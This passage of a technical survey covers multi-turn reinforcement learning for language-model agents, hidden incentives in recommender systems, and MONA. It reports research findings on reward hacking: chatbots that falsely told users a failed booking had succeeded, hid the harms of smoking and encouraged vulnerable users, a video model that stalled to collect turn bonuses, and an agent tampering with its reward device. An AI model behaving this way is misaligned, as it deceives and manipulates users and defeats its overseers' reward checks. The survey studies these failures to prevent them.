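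The table alone doesn't show that looking ahead made the difference, because neither baseline had any of this training. But on the document task, other copies trained on the same kinds of reward with $w = 0$ did worse than the ones that looked ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit for a reasonable amount of computation.

The coding version also asked more questions on a question-answering test it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the base model, but its rate of answering clear questions directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. So the model became better at telling the two apart (the gap between its rates of asking grew from about 7 points to 25), but it also became more likely to ask in general. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut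 the time spent by 10.4%, though one participant complained about having to repeat information.

This kind of training depends on how accurately the simulated user answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the answer helps, and compares simulators of different sizes. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, a simulator with 7 billion parameters gave answers that matched the user's intended goal in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. If the simulated user is supposed to want a word counter but answers as if it wanted a spell checker, a good question earns little reward or even a penalty. The assistant trained with the smaller simulator asked for clarification less often in cases that called for it.

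*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train without a simulator. A company deploys its current policy $\pi$ and records complete conversations with real users. It then fits a model to predict the return from each state and reply, which gives an estimate of $Q^\pi(s,a)$. It runs ordinary single-turn training with that estimate as the reward, deploys the new policy, and repeats.

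Single-turn training can solve a multi-turn problem. Suppose that in every state the new policy $\pi'$ picks replies whose average $Q^\pi$ is at least as high as that of the old policy $\pi$'s replies. Using $\pi'$ for the first reply and $\pi$ for the rest is then no worse than using $\pi$ throughout. For the same reason, switching to $\pi'$ for the second reply as well is no worse, and so on to the end of the conversation. Because the training maximises $Q^\pi$ for one reply at a time and never adds the values up over turns, it also avoids the problem that Marklund and colleagues described, in which an agent stays at a valuable state to collect its value repeatedly.

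Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation games, with one copy of a Qwen model as the learner and a fixed copy as its opponent. The reward came only at the end and depended on the deal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn. The single-turn baseline used $\gamma = 0$. These are the average returns on scenarios held back from training:

| Game | Before training | Single-turn | Multi-turn via $Q^\pi$ |
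|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Single-turn training nearly matched the new method when the only issue was price. The new method's advantage was larger in games with several issues, where it helps to find out what the other side cares about, though the camping game was an exception. In several games, the model learned to ask for its partner's priorities and then propose a complete deal sooner, although nobody rewarded it for asking. In two games, it also traded points that mattered little to it for points that mattered more.

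The guarantee depends on accurate value estimates. The estimate of $Q^\pi$ is reliable only for replies similar to those in the recordings, so if the deployed model never asks questions, the recordings contain no evidence of the value of asking them. If the model almost never reaches a deal, they contain hardly any reward to learn from.

### One outcome for many steps

The credit problem is harder for agents that use tools. A coding agent may read files, run tests and edit programs over dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. In the usual set-up, formalised in *Self-Credit* (2026), the model produces reasoning and an action at each turn, then receives an observation. It gets a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the task.

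The standard algorithm for this is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant baseline and credits the model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. GRPO does without the critic of an actor-critic method, which saves memory. It has the model attempt the same task $G$ times and compares each attempt with the group's average:

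$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it in the others.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a faulty program.

| Attempt | Steps | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the error log, fixes the faulty line | 1 | +0.5 |
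| B | Reads the log, deletes a file by mistake, restores it, fixes the line | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Reads the log, edits the wrong line | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Edits a line without reading the log | 0 | −0.5 |

B's mistaken deletion gets +0.5, and C gets −0.5 for reading the log, which was a good idea. *PBSD* (2026) shows where this comes from by writing the update out by turn $t$ and token $k$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t,k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{itk} \mid c_{itk})\Big]$$

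Here $y_{itk}$ is a single token of attempt $i$, and $c_{itk}$ is all the text before it. $A_i$ is outside the sum over turns and tokens, so it multiplies every term in that sum. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

The shared credit follows from the mathematics. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every step of an attempt has the same return, so REINFORCE would treat the steps alike too. Over many attempts the errors tend to cancel. Even in this group, reading the log receives +0.5 twice and −0.5 once, and deleting files would eventually appear in more failures than successes. But when each attempt contains dozens of steps, this takes many attempts, and each one takes minutes of computing.

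*ProCAP* (2026) also points out that if all the attempts at a task end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. With four attempts, this happens about 66% of the time when each has a 10% chance of success, and 12.5% of the time when each has a 50% chance. The group is therefore more likely to be useless on hard tasks, where the model has most to learn.

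### Credit for single turns

Assigning separate credit to each turn requires knowing how good the agent's position was before and after that turn. A critic was supposed to provide this information, and much of the recent work amounts to recovering it by other means.

GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds states that several attempts passed through and compares what the agent did next. Attempts A, B and C all reached the state just after the agent read the log. Their average reward is 0.67, so with no discounting C's wrong edit gets −0.67, while A's fix and B's deletion both get +0.33. GiGPO adds this, with an adjustable weight, to the credit for the whole attempt. C's edit now gets more of the blame, but the deletion still gets positive credit from this comparison because B happened to recover and there are only three visits to compare. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this sensitivity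 to small groups as the method's weakness.

We can get a better estimate by running new attempts from the middle of an old one. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for stretches of an attempt that look decisive. If 4 in 10 continuations succeed when started just before the agent reads the log, and 7 in 10 succeed when started just after, reading the log was worth about 0.3, and the tokens for that step get extra credit. The method adds credit only when the estimate is positive, so B's deletion would keep its +0.5. The extra runs take computing time, so the method checks only a few stretches instead of every turn.

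A teacher with more information than the agent can provide evidence using fewer resources. In *TAMTRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a long document in pieces and keep notes. The teacher is the same model, but it is given only the relevant parts of each piece. A turn earns more reward when the teacher assigns the agent's notes a higher probability, and this reward is multiplied by 1 if the final answer is correct and by 0 if it isn't. This prevents the agent from earning reward for notes that look good but don't lead to a correct answer. Good notes in a failed attempt also earn nothing, so C would still get no credit for reading the log.

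Other researchers have gone back to using a critic. In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one model plays everyone in a conversation, and the participants often want opposite things. GRPO doesn't suit this, because people in the same conversation aren't separate attempts at the same task. The researchers use PPO and divide the final reward in two stages, first among the turns, using a value estimate at the end of each turn, and then among the tokens in each turn. The model did better in role-played disputes than one trained with a reward for each utterance, and the gap was especially large for seeking compromises. GPT-5 judged the results and had also supplied the training rewards, though not on the measure of compromise.

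### Paying for extra turns

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests direct rewards for extra turns, which can help a model gather information. The model answers questions about long videos. It first sees a few frames spread over the video. At each turn it can request more frames from a certain stretch, ask which frame belongs to a certain time, or answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

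One experiment added 0.2 to the reward for each turn before the answer, up to a total of 0.6, whether or not the answer was right. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then fell abruptly around training step 270. By then, the model was repeating the command it was about to give instead of reasoning. It produced just enough valid output to reach another turn, then answered at random.

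With the bonus, such behaviour earns a fairly high reward. If there are six possible answers, a model that stalls for three turns and then guesses earns $0.6 + 1/6 \approx 0.77$ on average, compared with 0.5 for a model that answers straight away and is right half the time. A model that used the three turns well enough to be right half the time would earn more, 1.1, but stalling is much easier to learn.

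Training collapsed again, and sooner, around step 170, even when the reward gave the bonus only for correct answers. Under this rule, guessing after three wasted turns earns about 0.27 and no longer competes with careful work. He et al. conclude that the model came to prioritise the number of turns over coherent reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of turns also fell, and the model lost much of its bonus.

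GRPO may have contributed. Their version divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes advantages. Suppose four attempts are all correct and earn 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 because the last two took an extra turn. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the first two had been wrong and the last two right. Once the model answers a question reliably, the bonus is the only part of the reward that still differs between attempts, so it alone determines the advantages.

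A reward for correctly formatted output caused the opposite problem. The model stopped looking at the video, because each request for frames risked a formatting error and guessing immediately avoided that risk. The final design gives no bonus for the number of turns. It rewards certain useful requests, but only if the answer is correct and the requests fit the model's stated reasoning. On one benchmark, the resulting model answered 76.1% of questions correctly after looking at about 21 frames per video, compared with 72.0% for an earlier model that looked at 512.

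### More turns with the same reward model

Longer training episodes don't make a reward model harder to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In single-turn training, the score from the reward model kept rising, while the counsellor's result on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. This is **reward hacking**, in which the policy raises its score in ways that don't improve its replies or even make them worse. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

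Multi-turn training had much the same result as training on single replies, though there was some reason to hope it would help, because a reward model that receives the whole conversation can detect that the last three replies also began with "Okay". The researchers had the counsellor talk to a simulated patient for up to four replies, averaged the reward model's scores, and gave every reply in the conversation the same credit. The benchmark score improved at first and then declined while the reward model's score kept rising, and some of the same habits appeared, such as packing several questions into one.

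The experiment covers one task, its reward is an average of opinions about single replies, and it doesn't measure whether the patient got better. It therefore provides little evidence about training on an outcome that a program can check, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. Adding a second language model did help. It read samples of the counsellor's replies during training and wrote penalties for the tricks it found. With those penalties, the benchmark score stayed high in multi-turn training too.

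## When a learner steers its inputs against the designer's wishes

A system that predicts which article each visitor to a news site will click can become more accurate either because its model improves or because its visitors become easier to predict. Suppose half the visitors have narrow tastes, and the system predicts 90% of their clicks correctly. The other half have broad tastes, and it predicts 60% of theirs, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If a better model raised the figure for visitors with broad tastes to 70%, overall accuracy would rise to 80%. If those visitors left the site instead, overall accuracy would rise to 90%.

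The designers want better predictions, but the accuracy figure doesn't show where an improvement came from. Here, the learner's outputs change its own inputs, an effect that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named **auto-induced distributional shift** in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. If a crash predictor trained on summer data encounters snowy roads, the change in its inputs isn't auto-induced, because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

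In a recommender system, the shift can take two forms. **Covariate shift** changes who the users are, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. **Concept shift** changes what a given user wants. For example, people who have seen a false story before tend to find it more credible, so they may click on similar stories more often. If $x$ is the user and $y$ is the article they click, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ and concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$.

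These shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning system, for example, is meant to change its own later inputs. Research on performative prediction covers similar effects, but Krueger and colleagues asked which training methods lead a learner to exploit them.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is **revealed** to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is **hidden**. The learner **pursues** the incentive if it behaves that way.

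On the news site, there is an incentive to drive some people away whenever they are harder to predict than others. Training on each click separately can hide this incentive, because no update then depends on who visits next. The system may not act even on a revealed incentive if it can't work out which articles would make those people leave. Developers often hide incentives on purpose. For example, they keep test questions out of a model's training data so that it can't raise its score by memorising the answers.

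A recommender may still change people's interests by accident when its incentive to do so is hidden. It also has no incentive to keep those interests fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this lack of incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

If a learner doesn't exploit an opportunity to steer its inputs, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have had too little capacity, training or luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In both, the designer wants the learner to ignore its effect on later inputs.

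### A worse guess that lowers later error

In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and guesses two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both are drawn at random with mean 0. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but if the learner's guess for $y_2$ at the previous step was above 0.5, $y_1$ is exactly 0. The loss is the squared error.

The best guess for the current step is always 0 for both targets, which gives a total expected squared error of 2 if $\sigma^2 = 1$. A learner can lower this total by always guessing just over 0.5 for $y_2$, which makes the next target easier. Its expected error on $y_2$ rises from 1 to about 1.25, but it has no error on $y_1$, so its total is about 1.25.

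Ordinary gradient training passes this test. Each update to the guess for $y_2$ depends only on the current error, not on the lower error at the next step, and on average it pulls the guess towards 0.

### A game against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Last action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
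|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting brings 1/2 more reward now, whatever the agent did last time. But cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so it is an instrumental action worth taking whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2.

Suppose the agent cooperates on a share $p$ of all steps in a long run. The last action was then also "cooperate" on a share $p$ of steps. Each of those steps brings 1 more than it otherwise would, each act of cooperating costs 1/2, and the starting point is −1/2. The average reward is therefore

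$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

This is 0 for an agent that always cooperates and −1/2 for one that always defects. With $\gamma = 0$, however, the correct behaviour is to defect every time, and an agent that does so passes the test.

The agent can't observe its last action, and its policy is a single probability $p$ of cooperating. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE and $\gamma = 0$, so each update used only the immediate reward. Having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward for either action, so it cancels out of the average update, as a baseline does. What remains is the extra 1/2 for defecting, which makes the average update towards cooperating $-\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$. This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the agent learns to defect.

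### Choosing between learners

**Population-based training** adds a second layer of learning. It trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it compares their performance and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Researchers call the training of each learner the inner loop and the selection between learners the outer loop.

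In both tests, Krueger and colleagues left the inner loop unchanged and judged the learners only by their loss or reward on the last step of the interval. Large populations with short intervals often failed, guessing above 0.5 for $y_2$ in the prediction test and cooperating in the game.

Population-based training brought cooperation back even with an interval of one step, when selection depends on a single reward. The obvious explanation for the cooperation does not account for this result, because it relies on the outer loop covering a longer stretch of time, so that a learner that has cooperated throughout an interval is benefiting by the end.

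This can happen because a learner's current policy is evidence of what it did on the previous step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated then too, and so gets 0, while one that keeps defecting gets −1/2. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though cooperating on the latest step lowered its reward for that step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and selection copies one agent over another after every step. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps, and the rest of the table follows from the same rules if selection picks agent 1 when the two defectors tie for last place.

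| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Copies agent 2 over agent 1, with no effect |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1, with no effect |
| 5 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 2, with no effect |
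| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All the agents cooperate again |

Defecting spreads to one more agent, but each defector benefits for only one step, and selection then removes them both.

The same rule would preserve a population of settled defectors. An agent that switched to cooperating would get −1, the lowest reward, and selection would overwrite it immediately. This suggests that some learners need to cooperate early in training, which is more likely in a large population. With the starting policies in this test, about 2.3% of learners cooperate at least 88% of the time before any training. That is about 23 learners in a population of 1,000, but usually none in a population of 10. Short intervals between selection steps also help cooperation because learners have less time to learn defection in the inner loop.

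To check that a longer time horizon can also restore cooperation, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the summed reward of each interval. Cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step. Over ten steps, for example, always cooperating loses 10 × 1/2 = 5 in reward but adds 9 to the rewards within the interval.

### How a myopic Q-learner comes to cooperate

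Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without any outer loop. They used Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$, which here means keeping an average of the immediate rewards for each action. Since the agent can't observe its last action, it has just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It picks the action with the higher estimate, except on one step in ten, when it picks at random.

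If each action followed cooperation half the time, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. This moves the estimates toward 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, which makes cooperating look better.

An example shows how this can keep an agent cooperating. In the experiment, the agent started as if it had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5. When the two actions tie, it cooperates. Suppose it has since cooperated 20 times, for a reward of 0 each time, and then defects once at random.

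| Step | Last action | Action now | Reward | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 21 | Cooperate | Defect (random) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | Defect | Cooperate | −1 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 23 | Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 | −0.048 | 0.167 |
| 24 | Defect | Defect | −0.5 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 25 | Defect | Defect | −0.5 | −0.048 | −0.1 |
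| 26 | Defect | Cooperate | −1 | −0.091 | −0.1 |
| 27 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | −0.087 | −0.1 |

At step 23, the estimate for defecting is higher, so the agent defects. The first defection gives a reward of 0.5, but the next two each follow a defection and give −0.5. The estimate for defecting averages only a few rewards, so it falls quickly, and the agent goes back to cooperating. Cooperating at step 26 gives −1, but the estimate for cooperating hardly changes because it averages 22 rewards. The agent then cooperates until random defections have raised the estimate for defecting again.

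In three of the five runs shown in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Both estimates stayed close to −0.07. If the two averages are equal, each equals the average of all rewards, $(p-1)/2$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time the agent cooperates. Setting this to −0.07 gives $p = 0.86$.

The outcome depends on luck in the first few steps. If the agent has cooperated only once before it randomly defects, the −1 that follows lowers the estimate for cooperating to −0.5. Repeated defection brings the estimate for defecting down towards −0.5 but never below it, so the agent keeps defecting. In runs that ended this way, the estimates were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting.

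Across 30 runs, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The pattern remained after 50,000 steps, though nobody has proved that it lasts for ever. Without the artificial memory and the cooperative start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but gives little reason to think that Q-learning often fails in this way. An agent that could observe its last action would keep separate estimates for when it had just cooperated and when it had just defected, and defecting would have the higher estimate in both cases.

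*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports that two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other switched back and forth between defecting and cooperating. They cooperated much of the time when the gain from joint cooperation was large. Retaliation can't explain this, because neither program remembered earlier moves.

### Moving learners between environments

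Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called **context swapping**. It trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step, so that learner $i$ is in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at step $t$. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Under population-based training, that next learner is a competitor, so selection is less likely to copy the cooperator.

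Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, swapping prevented lasting cooperation in every run, because each copy's last action came from a different learner.

The method relies on the copies staying similar and not influencing one another. It failed in a test on a simulated news site.

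### A simulated news site

The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type had a level of loyalty, which set how often people of that type visited, and a level of interest in each type of article. At every step, the program drew a visitor, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the visitor clicked on an article according to their interests. Two things then changed:

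- The visitor's type became more or less loyal, depending on its interest in the top article.
- Its interest in that type of article increased, and the program rescaled its interests so that the others shrank.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks by supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 such networks with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate networks every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

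Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the user base change faster, and people's interests changed faster and by a larger amount. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. The simulation's rules made some shift unavoidable, so the experiment tests only whether selection increases it.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more because it shows them more of what they like, so the researchers compared networks with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, networks with selection had caused more shift than those without it, but at low accuracy they had caused less. This supports the idea that selection favoured networks that made their users easier to predict. It is weaker evidence than the two tests, though, because accuracy also rises when users become more alike, so it isn't independent of the shift.

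Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without such training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because, once the copies of the environment have developed different users, the best recommendations also differ, and each swap gives a network users it hasn't adapted to.

This toy environment can't show how large the effect would be on a real platform, or whether it would occur at all. The researchers wrote the rule that every recommendation increases interest, so simulated users never tire of a subject. They also call the site "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results held only when loyalty changed faster than interests and user types started out about equally common. The experiments do show that changing only the training procedure, while keeping the same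 reward or loss, can change how a learner behaves.

### Training a recommender to look ahead

The designers of these tests tried to keep the learner short-sighted, but many platforms train recommenders for long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied how such a system might affect its users' preferences.

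In one simulation, users chose items from a list, and their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

The researchers trained one recommender on immediate engagement and another on engagement over the whole interaction. They measured engagement by how well the chosen items matched the user's current preferences. They also scored the same items by the preferences the user had at the start, and by those the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

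| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, trained on all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users engaged 31% more with the long-horizon recommender than with the myopic one, but the items they chose had about zero value when judged by their starting preferences. The long-horizon recommender had gathered most users in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so myopic training reduced the influence on users without removing it.

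The last two rows show recommenders trained to do well on all three scores at once. The long-horizon version kept users closer to their starting preferences. Its high sum is partly expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, below the level of the plain myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

Unlike hiding an incentive, this remedy requires the designer to decide which changes in preference are acceptable. A system that tried only to preserve users' starting preferences would resist changes the users might welcome, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want that either.

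A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated them from simulated records of what users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained on this estimated model had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained without the penalty. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, which greatly understated the problem. They had also chosen a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they warn that not every real setting is like this.

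### Evidence from platforms

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, now ranks content partly by what it predicts users will do later. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system that predicts a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session. The site combines this prediction with its predictions of immediate engagement. In a randomised test on the home page, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with some meaningful activity by 0.36%.

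Another of the site's rewards encourages a change in what users want, which the designers intended. It doubles the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with an item unlike any of their established interests. In a test, this raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use by 0.18%. We can't tell from the designers' measures whether users would have endorsed the change, or how much of the extra engagement came from better predictions rather than changed interests.

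Choosing which version to keep can also act as an outer loop. When Pinterest introduced a penalty for items that people opened and quickly closed, overall results on the home page improved at first. Over a longer period, the team found that less regular users were becoming less active, so it changed the penalty and tested the new version for a month. If a company keeps whichever version does best after a month, it selects for effects on users that take a month to appear, even if it trains each version only on immediate clicks. This selection is much weaker than population-based training because the company compares only a few versions and people make the final decision.

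Retraining can also work against a platform's explicit aim. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities encouraging people to go to bed. Users randomly chosen for the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the platform late at night during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

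Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign supplied that information, and later recommendations included more related content. Changes in the content of the users' feeds support this explanation. A recommender that only fits the latest data would also respond to the new clicks, so the result doesn't require a system that looks ahead.

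An experiment on the social network X provides evidence of concept shift in real people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users in 2023 to seven weeks of either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged. Their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but their party allegiance didn't change detectably. At the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't.

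Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so its influence continues after they turn it off. These accounts also affect what any later feed can show, so the change in the system's inputs lasts. The two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also gives no evidence that the algorithm promoted certain posts because of how they would change people.

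*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the range of concepts in a large collection of real chatbot conversations narrowed around the release of some new model versions. This partly supports the idea of a feedback loop in which people and models make each other more uniform, but other changes around the same time may have caused the narrowing.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether training can teach a chatbot to influence the people who rate it. They repeatedly trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

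In one setting, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then decided whether to try it and continued the conversation. The simulation assumed that users who tried it would have a good experience and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, and many more users tried the harmful activity. It was therefore changing its next input in a way that raised its later ratings. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because real users would often regret such a choice.

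In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly if it admitted the error. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

The researchers also simulated conversations about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Each conversation lasted only one exchange, so the reply couldn't affect a later input, and the chatbot was just learning what each user would reward. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It can therefore be hard to distinguish a hidden incentive from one that a system pursues with very few people, unless developers test the system with those people.

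Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by mixing in ordinary safety training, which reduced them only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

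## Training on approval instead of later outcomes

Training that credits an action only with its immediate reward can't teach an agent to tamper with something now to collect more reward later. It also can't teach useful preparation, such as recharging a battery or reading an error log before editing a program. A purely myopic agent is therefore unlikely to carry out long schemes but is also of little use on long tasks.

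*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to prevent the tampering and keep the preparation. At each step, an overseer (a person, or a model standing in for one) predicts how useful the agent's action will be for the rest of the task. Training adds this prediction to the action's immediate reward and ignores what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

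The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed MONA to prevent **multi-step reward hacking**, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough by itself. For example, an agent might block a security camera and then do what the camera was there to prevent. MONA does not address **single-step reward hacking**, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating.

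Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step reward hacking to be harder to detect than single-step reward hacking. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations so unfamiliar that people can't judge them.

### The two objectives

| Training | What the action at step $t$ should maximise |
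|---|---|
| Ordinary | $r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big]$ |
| MONA | $r(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$ |

The objectives of ordinary training and MONA both include a term for the future. Ordinary training uses the reward that later arrives, while MONA uses the approval $r^A$, which the overseer gives without seeing what follows. Potential-based shaping also adds a forward-looking term, but it preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even if it exploits a flaw in that reward.

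Suppose that state L in the two-state problem has a third action, "tamper". Tampering gives no reward now but breaks the device that calculates the reward, so the agent receives 100 at every later step. The overseer doesn't know this and assumes that tampering leaves the agent in L. The overseer also isn't very good at the task and would always choose "take". It forecasts the reward that it would earn itself from the next state onwards.

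| Action in L | Immediate reward | Overseer's forecast | MONA total | Value in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 | 811 |
| Invest | 0 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Tamper | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 900 |

Ordinary training favours tampering. Taking is worth 811 because the agent can tamper one step later. MONA favours investing, even though the overseer never recognised the tampering as a problem and would not have chosen to invest. An agent that copied the overseer would choose to take at every step and get a return of 10.

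Farquhar and colleagues proved that this improvement holds more generally. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the MONA policy. However, both results measure success by the reward as written, so if the approval came from the best policy for the broken device, the MONA agent would tamper too.

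### What an agent gains by controlling

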